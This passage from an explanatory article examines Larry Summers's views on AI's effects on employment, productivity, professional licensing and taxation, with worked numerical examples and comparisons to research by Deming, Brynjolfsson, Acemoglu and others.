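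These companies mattered to him because AI can help build better AI. He liked to say that electricity, by contrast, does not make more electricity. He thought this feedback raised the chance of a "very profound kind of discontinuity" within a decade. By September 2025 he was also more hopeful about productivity. He thought the anecdotal evidence was stronger than in 1995, when Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, correctly predicted faster productivity growth.

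### Cheaper work and the demand for it

Even if AI takes over much of a profession's work, the profession need not shrink. In the 2025 interview, Summers said whether it does would vary by sector and often depend on the elasticity of demand, as it had in farming. He thought anyone highly confident about these elasticities in the very long run was probably making a mistake.

Suppose lawyers draft 1,000 contracts a year and spend ten hours on each, or 10,000 hours in all. AI then cuts the time per contract to five hours, and the price halves too.

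| Elasticity of demand | Contracts | Hours of legal work | Change in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,414 | 7,070 | −29% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 2,828 | 14,140 | +41% |

The number of contracts is multiplied by 2 raised to the power of the elasticity. A fairly small difference in how clients respond therefore determines whether the profession loses more than a quarter of its work or gains two fifths.

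The favorable case depends on lawyers still spending five hours on each contract. If AI drafts the whole contract, sales can grow tenfold without creating any work for lawyers. Elasticity is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI will replace workers while it does only parts of jobs, but a weak one if it comes to do almost all forms of labor. People would then depend on the remaining work, which Summers told Walker would be activities that inherently take time and human contact. He said these would make up a growing share of the economy.

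In 2025, Summers expected less change than AI researchers, who he said tended to talk of 10% productivity growth and 25% unemployment, but much more than many people with a more conventional outlook. He did not give an unemployment figure of his own.

### A century of changing occupations

Summers's most careful work on the subject came out in October 2024, the month he spoke to Walker. *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024) measured how much the mix of American jobs had changed since 1880. David Deming is an economist at Harvard, where Christopher Ong was a research fellow. The three used the US census up to 2000 and two large government surveys after that, and sorted workers aged 18 to 64 into 20 occupational groups.

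Their measure, occupational churn, adds up the changes in each occupational group's share of employment over a decade, counting gains and losses alike. Between 2012 and 2022 sales jobs fell from 10.8% to 9.1% of employment, which adds 1.7 percentage points. Business jobs rose from 4.4% to 5.8%, which adds another 1.4. Since one group's gain is another's loss, the measure counts every shift twice, so a churn of 10 points means that 5% of employment has moved between groups.

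The three economists found that the job market was unusually calm during the decades when people worried most about computers. Churn was highest from 1940 to 1970, when farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 percentage points and workers moved from railroads to road transport. The years from 1990 to 2017 were the most stable in the record. Deming told the Harvard Gazette in *Is AI already shaking up labor market?* (2025) that they had expected to write a paper saying not much was changing.

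Then the pace picked up. Churn from 2010 to 2019 was lower than in almost any decade since the 1880s, but from 2010 to 2022 it was higher than in any period since the 1970s. Part of the increase may come from comparing a twelve-year span with shorter ones. Deming and colleagues identified four trends:

- Low-paid and middle-paid occupations each lost about 2 points of employment share between 2016 and 2022, while high-paid occupations gained slightly more than 4. In the 2000s, jobs had grown at both the bottom and the top.
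- Low-paid service work, such as cleaning and food service, stopped growing in the early 2010s. By 2024 employment in every category except health support was close to its level of twenty years earlier.
- Jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics rose from 6.5% of employment in 2010 to nearly 10% in 2024. Computer occupations accounted for about 60% of the increase.
- Retail sales jobs fell from 7.5% of employment in 2013 to 5.7% in 2023, a loss of 850,000 jobs.

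Little of this can be due to ChatGPT, which was less than two years old. Deming and colleagues blamed the stall in service work on rising wages and a tight labor market. They pointed to online shops to explain the loss of retail sales jobs. Those shops had used an earlier kind of AI since the mid-2010s to set prices, recommend products and manage stock. Online retail also created work, as the number of stockers and order fillers rose by about a million, more than the number of sales jobs lost.

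Churn also excludes much of what had worried Summers since 2013. It measures changes in each occupation's share of employment, so it would stay at zero if every occupation lost a tenth of its workers. It does not measure falling pay or the growing number of prime-age men without work.

Deming and colleagues expected secretarial, clerical and sales jobs to keep shrinking. Secretaries, typists and similar staff had already fallen from 5.8% of employment in 1990 to 2.2%. But they thought that in the near term AI was more likely to raise what firms expect of knowledge workers than to replace them. Writing a business plan or translating computer code would become easy, while analysis and decisions would become more valuable. Deming told the Harvard Gazette, for example, that in the next recession bosses who used to wait two days for a memo would want it in two hours. The three economists recommended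 more public investment in technical education and retraining, though in 2015 Summers had dismissed reliance on training as an evasion.

This is much milder than "almost all forms of human labor", mostly because the timeframes differ. Summers used that phrase about change over a generation, and he too expected modest effects at first. The paper is also partly about tasks rather than whole jobs, and AI can take over a doctor's diagnoses without replacing the doctor.

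Deming and colleagues suggested that demand for good ideas and analysis "may be nearly unlimited", which assumes a high elasticity. A year later Summers warned against being confident about that. Deming and colleagues also expected AI to spread over decades, as electricity did. Edison invented his light bulb in 1879, but only 3% of American homes had electric lighting twenty years later. Summers's remark that electricity does not make more electricity is a reason to doubt that comparison. If AI speeds up its own development, earlier technologies are a poor guide to its pace.

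### Young workers, programmers and drivers

The best evidence so far comes from the payroll company ADP. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen compared occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. They found no widespread job losses, which matched Summers's prediction for the first three years. But from November 2022 to June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15% a year earlier.

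Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employers were mainly hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and employment was flat or rising where people use it more as an aid. Employment fell for young workers in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and rose for experienced workers in jobs that rely on knowledge from practice.

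These findings support Summers's view that AI would replace cognitive work, but he contrasted doctors with nurses, while the payroll data suggest a divide between beginners and experienced workers. The 2024 forecast that firms would expect more of knowledge workers without replacing them fits experienced workers better than young ones.

How much of the gap AI caused is still uncertain. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo has argued that young people struggle because employers in general are neither hiring nor firing much (Fortune, 2026). A general hiring freeze does not explain why occupations exposed to AI do worse. The gap also persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms or account for interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the payroll data than in national surveys. Some of the divergence also began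 before generative AI was widely used.

Programmers are the clearest case among the professions. The first version of the study, in August 2025, found significant declines among young software engineers and customer service workers, according to TIME (2025). In the 2024 paper, by contrast, computer occupations were growing fast. The study later found that the gap remains when computer occupations are excluded, so programmers don't fully explain it.

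Economists disagree about how much of their own work AI could do. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) wrote that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the White House Council of Economic Advisers did with a staff of about 35 when he chaired it. He thought AI could easily have done 95% of his work as a junior staff member in the 1990s, but not the chair's work of briefing the president, attending meetings and testifying to Congress. This resembles Summers's distinction between IQ and EQ, applied to tasks within one office. It is one former chair's judgment, and many of Furman's friends and former colleagues objected when he first made the point.

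The prediction about doctors and nurses remains untested. The August update has no separate figures for them, and health care is one of the sectors where the payroll data and national surveys disagree most. In his paper with Deming, Summers also gave a reason why doctors might keep their jobs even if AI makes diagnoses. People want to live longer as they grow richer, so he and his co-authors thought higher productivity was unlikely to reduce health care employment by much.

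Summers said in March 2024 that driverless vehicles had not put any driver out of work, and he said the same about truck drivers that December. If driverless taxis gave 500,000 rides a week and a full-time driver gave 80, the taxis would be doing the work of more than 6,000 drivers. The number who lost work could be much smaller, because some passengers would otherwise have driven themselves or stayed at home. But driverless vehicles would then have measurable output, so his 2024 use of them as an example of a technology without it would be out of date.

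### The dispute with Acemoglu

Daron Acemoglu, the MIT economist who had argued that the tax system favors automation, expects far less from AI. In June 2026 he estimated that it would raise total factor productivity, meaning output relative to all the labor and capital used to produce it, by about 0.55% over ten years. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, that he thought companies could profitably automate only about 5% of tasks in the near term, raising GDP by 1% or 1.5%.

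In 2024 Acemoglu estimated that AI could meaningfully affect 4.6% of tasks within a decade, and he took an average productivity gain of about 14% from existing studies (Fortune, 2024). Multiplying the two gives 0.64%, close to his published figure of 0.66%.

Summers told Walker that he had huge respect for Acemoglu but did not find this analysis convincing. He said it left out the possibility that AI would speed up science and social science or improve decisions. He compared the analysis to IBM's supposed conclusion that the world needed only five mainframe computers, and to AT&T's failure to imagine a million mobile phones.

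Acemoglu had acknowledged the omission, writing in 2024 that AI might revolutionize science and that there was "a huge degree of uncertainty". MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports that his calculation also excluded the use of AI to predict the shapes of proteins. He said critics were free to argue that what he had excluded was important. In the 2026 interview he added that huge productivity gains from automation would require something close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work, and that he doubted it was near.

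What Acemoglu's calculation excludes matters more than the exact share of tasks AI can automate. In *What if the AI boosters are wrong?* (Warner 2024), Acemoglu said he would reconsider if AI could automate about 40% of a typical worker's tasks. Even then, with a 14% gain on each task, his method would yield only 5.6% over ten years, or about half a percentage point a year. For AI to bring anything like an industrial revolution, it must either improve tasks by much more than 14% or create products and discoveries that the calculation does not count. The 14% is also a weak basis for a ten-year forecast, because it is based on tools that existed by 2024 and AI has improved greatly since.

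The two economists are closer on jobs than these numbers suggest. Acemoglu wants more attention paid to AI's "displacement and unequalizing roles". He and Pascual Restrepo had earlier argued that workers have most to fear from "so-so" technologies such as automated checkout, which replace people without raising productivity much. The workers affected can therefore suffer real losses even when output rises only slightly.

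## Who gains from AI and what government should do, 2023 to 2026

In his 2023 interview with GZERO Media, Summers predicted that AI would affect people with access to power before it affected ordinary workers. Doctors and lawyers have much more influence over the law than the typists and telephone operators whom earlier machines replaced. He thought the probable result was "restrictionist and protectionist policies" that would slow the technology down or limit what the public gained from it.

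### How a license can protect a profession

Summers did not name a particular policy, but licensing is an obvious candidate. American states allow only licensed people to practice medicine or law. If a state treats AI diagnosis as the practice of medicine, a software company cannot sell diagnoses directly to patients, however accurate they are.

In a hypothetical example, patients buy 1,000 consultations a year at $200 each, and AI cuts the cost of providing one to $50. Under open competition, the price falls to $50 and, with an elasticity of demand of 0.5, patients buy 2,000. If only doctors may sell AI consultations and they keep charging $200, they make an extra $150 on each of 1,000 consultations, or $150,000 a year. This is economic rent, because $50 would have covered the cost. Patients lose that $150,000 and, with this demand curve, a further $50,000 that nobody receives, because they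 go without 1,000 consultations that were worth more to them than $50 each.

A license alone might not keep the price at $200. Doctors with AI could see many more patients and would have reason to undercut one another, unless the profession also limited the number of doctors or fixed their fees. A rule that a doctor must spend a set time on every case would be worse for everyone, because it would cancel the saving.

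The case for licensing is that patients can seldom judge a diagnosis themselves and need someone to be accountable for it. According to Benzinga's *Larry Summers Says Halting AI Would Be To 'Cede Field'*, Summers told Bloomberg in June 2024 that a halt would help America's potential adversaries, but that safe use required strong regulation. On NEJM AI Grand Rounds that December, he said that faster and more accurate diagnosis raised few hard questions of values, and that people would keep making the resulting choices for quite some time. On that view, limiting the software's error rate protects patients, but reserving diagnosis for doctors regardless of that rate mainly protects doctors.

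Summers had seen similar behavior in his own profession. In the World Economic Forum's *Debating Education*, at Davos on January 22, 2025, he compared universities to firms owned by their workers, which put job security first and avoid painful changes. He said that every major American corporation had fundamentally reorganized itself seven times in fifty years, while no major university had done so once. Michael Spence, the president of University College London, replied that the University of Sydney, which he used to run, had outlasted every Australian company of its age because its scholars kept adapting. Summers attributed such longevity to network effects, meaning that good professors and students go where the others already are. He was discussing universities' resistance to change in general, but professors who control their own institutions are also well placed to keep AI out of their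 jobs.

### Whether AI companies have too much power

In the September 2025 interview, Summers was asked whether a few technology companies were becoming digital robber barons, and he was doubtful. He said that quite a number of companies were competing fiercely to build large models, and that whenever he heard about monopoly, he soon read an article about overbuilding and ruinous competition, as with the railroads. He also did not see AI companies using their power as employers to hold down researchers' pay. He thought that Lina Khan, who had pursued large technology companies as head of the Federal Trade Commission, had mostly gone in the wrong direction.

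Summers was still on OpenAI's board when he said this. He also said he could easily be wrong, and when the interviewer pressed him on concentrated power, he answered that he did not know.

Competition limits what any one company can charge, but it does not determine how income is divided between workers and owners. Summers's 2013 equation shows this. In the example with 400 machines and 100 workers, every market is competitive, and the labor share still falls from 50% to 20%.

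Paul Krugman, a Nobel laureate in economics, thinks AI could hurt workers even before it replaces them. In *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, Krugman (2026) argued that data centers have so far drawn investment away from other uses. He cited an estimate that a 200-megawatt data center for training AI costs about $8.2 billion, and typical estimates that one employs 50 to 150 people once it is running. The average American worker uses about $700,000 of fixed assets, so the same money invested elsewhere would support more than 10,000 jobs.

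The 2013 equation roughly illustrates the effect on pay. If owners moved 40 of the 400 machines to a use that employs nobody, the wage would fall from 1 to 0.95, because each worker would have less equipment. This assumes total investment is fixed. If foreign savings paid for the data centers, other industries need not lose any equipment. Krugman's comparison also leaves out jobs at companies that use the computing power.

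Others worry more about politics. In a passage quoted in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), Acemoglu asked whose objectives AI models follow, and pointed to the soaring wealth and political influence of AI leaders. Summers's evidence of competition does not address that concern, because companies that compete fiercely for customers can still want the same favors from government, such as low taxes on capital.

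Jennifer Harris, an economic official in the Biden administration, argued in the New York Times that AI could be built to make human expertise more valuable but was so far doing the opposite, as Benjamin Daniel (2026) recounts in *We are witnessing the rise of a new aristocracy*. A speaker at a July conference of the Federal Reserve Board (2026) said that AI might help lower- and middle-income workers most, or might eliminate some of their jobs while enriching people at the top.

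### Planning or adapting

Summers said in a September 2025 interview that he was of two minds about steering these changes, and that above all he distrusted anyone who was sure of the answer. Some days he thought that nothing guarantees a good result when everyone simply pursues their own interest, and other days he remembered that confident planners with strong visions had done enormous harm. He did not want to copy the state economic planning of 1960s France, and said he instinctively favored "fast feedback and adaptation".

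He had made a similar argument in October 2024, when he told Walker that setting up a single structure to govern AI could be very damaging if it proved to be the wrong one. He did not rule out nationalizing some parts of AI, but thought nationalization would be a poor main policy. He pointed out that computing had become central to national security without being nationalized, and that the government had put a man on the moon by directing the project closely, without owning all of it.

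In July 2026 more than 200 economists and technologists, including 16 Nobel laureates, warned in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) of an economic transformation larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution, and called for urgent preparation. Within days the statement had almost 2,000 signatories, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). Summers had also wanted economists to spend more time on these questions, relative to subjects such as liquidity in derivatives markets. But he wanted them to reflect on the questions, and he doubted that extensive study could produce a good plan.

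His uncertainty doesn't necessarily justify waiting. Tawil (2026) argued in *The AI Labor Debate* that the case for acting now holds whether AI hollows out jobs, reshapes them gradually or creates new ones. Adaptation works when problems show up early and government can respond quickly. The payroll data on young workers met the first condition by showing the employment gap widening within a year. The second is harder because Congress has to agree on a response. A benefit that automatically lasts longer when joblessness passes a set level would avoid that delay without requiring anyone to forecast which jobs AI will replace.

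### What universities should teach

Summers said less about education in these years than in 2015, and he did not propose a curriculum. His fullest statement was at Davos in January 2025. Raquel Bernal of the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia wanted universities to form virtuous people and good citizens. Summers thought their mission was "fundamentally cognitive and intellectual", partly because universities choose professors for their knowledge and he knew of no evidence that professors were morally better than other people.

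This is hard to reconcile with his March 2024 forecast, reported by Daniel, that emotional intelligence would come to matter more than IQ. A university that trains only the intellect would be preparing students for the work he expected AI to take over first. Sian Beilock, the president of Dartmouth College, gave a partial answer on the same panel when she said that students learn to work with others from coaches, theater productions and one another, so professors need not teach it.

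Summers said the last time his success had depended on him alone was his general exam in graduate school. He therefore thought universities should develop students' ability to cooperate, but he did not know how to grade a group of five or measure one person's contribution. He was also unsure about AI tutors. They could fit lessons to each student's weaknesses, but a student who gets better help from AI than from a friend has less reason to seek out the friend.

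Summers was wary of predicting which skills would be in demand. He said the country had 10,000 more tellers after banks installed cash machines, probably because customers visited more often and tellers sold them other services. Teller numbers have since fallen as customers moved online, so the example is better evidence that such forecasts are hard than that jobs will survive. He came closest to giving career advice in the Harvard Gazette in February 2025, when he said that everybody should be thinking about AI, whatever their job.

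### Taxes and the safety net

In response to an audience question in September 2025, Summers gave his clearest answer on who should receive the gains from AI. As in his 2013 lecture, he expected government to grow. He thought that even if AI replaced nobody, government would need a larger share of GDP than in 1990 just to maintain the same level of service. He and Natasha Sarin, a Yale law professor, had put the increase at about 5% of GDP, though he did not place much weight on the figure.

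Summers would first raise taxes on those most able to pay. But he noted that European social democracies have less progressive taxes than the United States, and he expected the answer to be "very broad-based taxes" that fund more social insurance. Such a system can still redistribute a great deal. If two people have incomes of $200,000 and $20,000, a flat 20% tax raises $44,000, enough to give each of them services worth $22,000. They end up with $182,000 and $38,000, so the richer person has less than five times as much as the poorer one, down from ten times.

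He did not say which broad-based taxes he meant, and the choice matters if AI replaces workers. In the example with 400 machines, a 30% tax on wages raises 30 before substitution and only 15 afterward, although output has grown by a quarter. A consumption tax also reaches what owners spend. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, found that consumption taxes could become the main source of revenue if AI displaces labor. But they warned that machines able to do virtually all valuable work might gradually erode human consumption as a tax base too. This could happen, for example, if owners put most of their income into more machines.

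Summers was "unconvinced" by a universal basic income. Semafor reported in April 2026 that Elon Musk favors something like it, as does Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which Summers helped to oversee. Summers doubted that comfort without a vocation makes people happy, and he thought it wasteful to treat everyone alike. A payment to an 86-year-old or a disabled person has little effect on how much they work, so government can support them generously without reducing output much. A universal payment divides the money among more people and may lead others to work less.

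The argument about waste weakens if AI can do almost all human labor, because there would be little work left to discourage. The argument about purpose remains, but a displaced worker loses the vocation either way, and without a basic income may lose the comfort as well. Summers's evidence was also thin. He had told NEJM AI Grand Rounds that he knew of no systematic study of people who inherit great wealth, the group he used as a comparison. He acknowledged that he might have found equally clever arguments against Social Security in 1934.

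On the same podcast he argued that AI would not bring such abundance that people had nothing left to strive for. The supply of beachfront property and copper is limited, and some goods, such as a place at the top school, are valuable because few people can have them. Relative income would decide who gets these things even in a very rich society.

Summers instead wanted better social insurance and perhaps more help for struggling places, which he thought economists had not explored enough. Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* also rejects a basic income, but calls on government to steer AI toward improving jobs and to create new jobs where AI destroys them. To steer AI this way, officials would have to know in advance which uses help workers, and in 2017 Summers doubted that even experts could tell.

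### The earlier remedies and a displaced lawyer

Summers designed most of his earlier remedies for low-paid workers and did not say how they would work for professionals, so the calculations below are not his.

His 2017 wage subsidy, which fell from $4 an hour on a wage of $8 to $3 on a wage of $10, would reach zero at $16, or about $32,000 a year for full-time work, if extended in a straight line. A lawyer who loses a job paying $60 an hour would get nothing if she found one at $30 or found no job at all. Stretching the subsidy so that it runs out at $60 would add only about $2.30 an hour to a wage of $30.

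Wage insurance, which pays part of the difference between a worker's old wage and a new, lower one, would fit this case better. If it covered half the difference, the lawyer would receive $15 an hour from it. But it would miss the graduates whom employers never hired, because they have no old wage to insure. They are the group for whom the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found the employment gap. The wage subsidy would reach those who settled for low-paid work, but it would not give them the start in a profession they had missed.

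Progressive income taxes adjust to gains and losses without officials having to decide whether AI caused them. A lawyer whose income falls pays less, and an owner whose income rises pays more. But the American income tax system taxes a rise in share prices only when the owner sells, and heirs can avoid tax on gains made before they inherit. If AI's gains come mostly as rising share prices, the estate tax loopholes that Summers wanted to close in 2015 matter more now than they did then.

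His campaign against economic rents still applies, but it would hurt some of the people AI threatens. Trimming overgenerous patents could make AI cheaper. Loosening professional licensing would lower legal and medical bills, but also lawyers' and doctors' incomes. Summers had favored stronger unions for ordinary workers, and a professional association that resists AI is doing something similar for its members. But the unions he wanted would take a share of employers' profits, while licensing rules raise costs for patients and clients, many of whom are poorer than the professionals they pay.

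### After November 2025

The September 2025 interview appears to be Summers's last public statement on AI and work. When he withdrew from public life that November, he lost regular outlets for his opinions, including positions at Bloomberg News and the New York Times, according to CBS News' *Larry Summers resigning from Harvard University over Jeffrey Epstein ties*. In February 2026 he announced his retirement from Harvard and said he looked forward "in time" to research and commentary on global economic issues, according to Fortune's *Larry Summers to resign from Harvard with Epstein ties under review* (2026).

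In April he declined an on-the-record interview with the news site Semafor. *Larry Summers’ new chart sounds the inflation alarm* (Smith, 2026) reported his views on inflation and federal debt secondhand, saying he was telling associates that American public finances were close to a crisis. Smith added that populist policies and hostility to tax enforcement keep the country from raising taxes effectively, and the larger public sector that Summers favored in 2025 depends on raising them.
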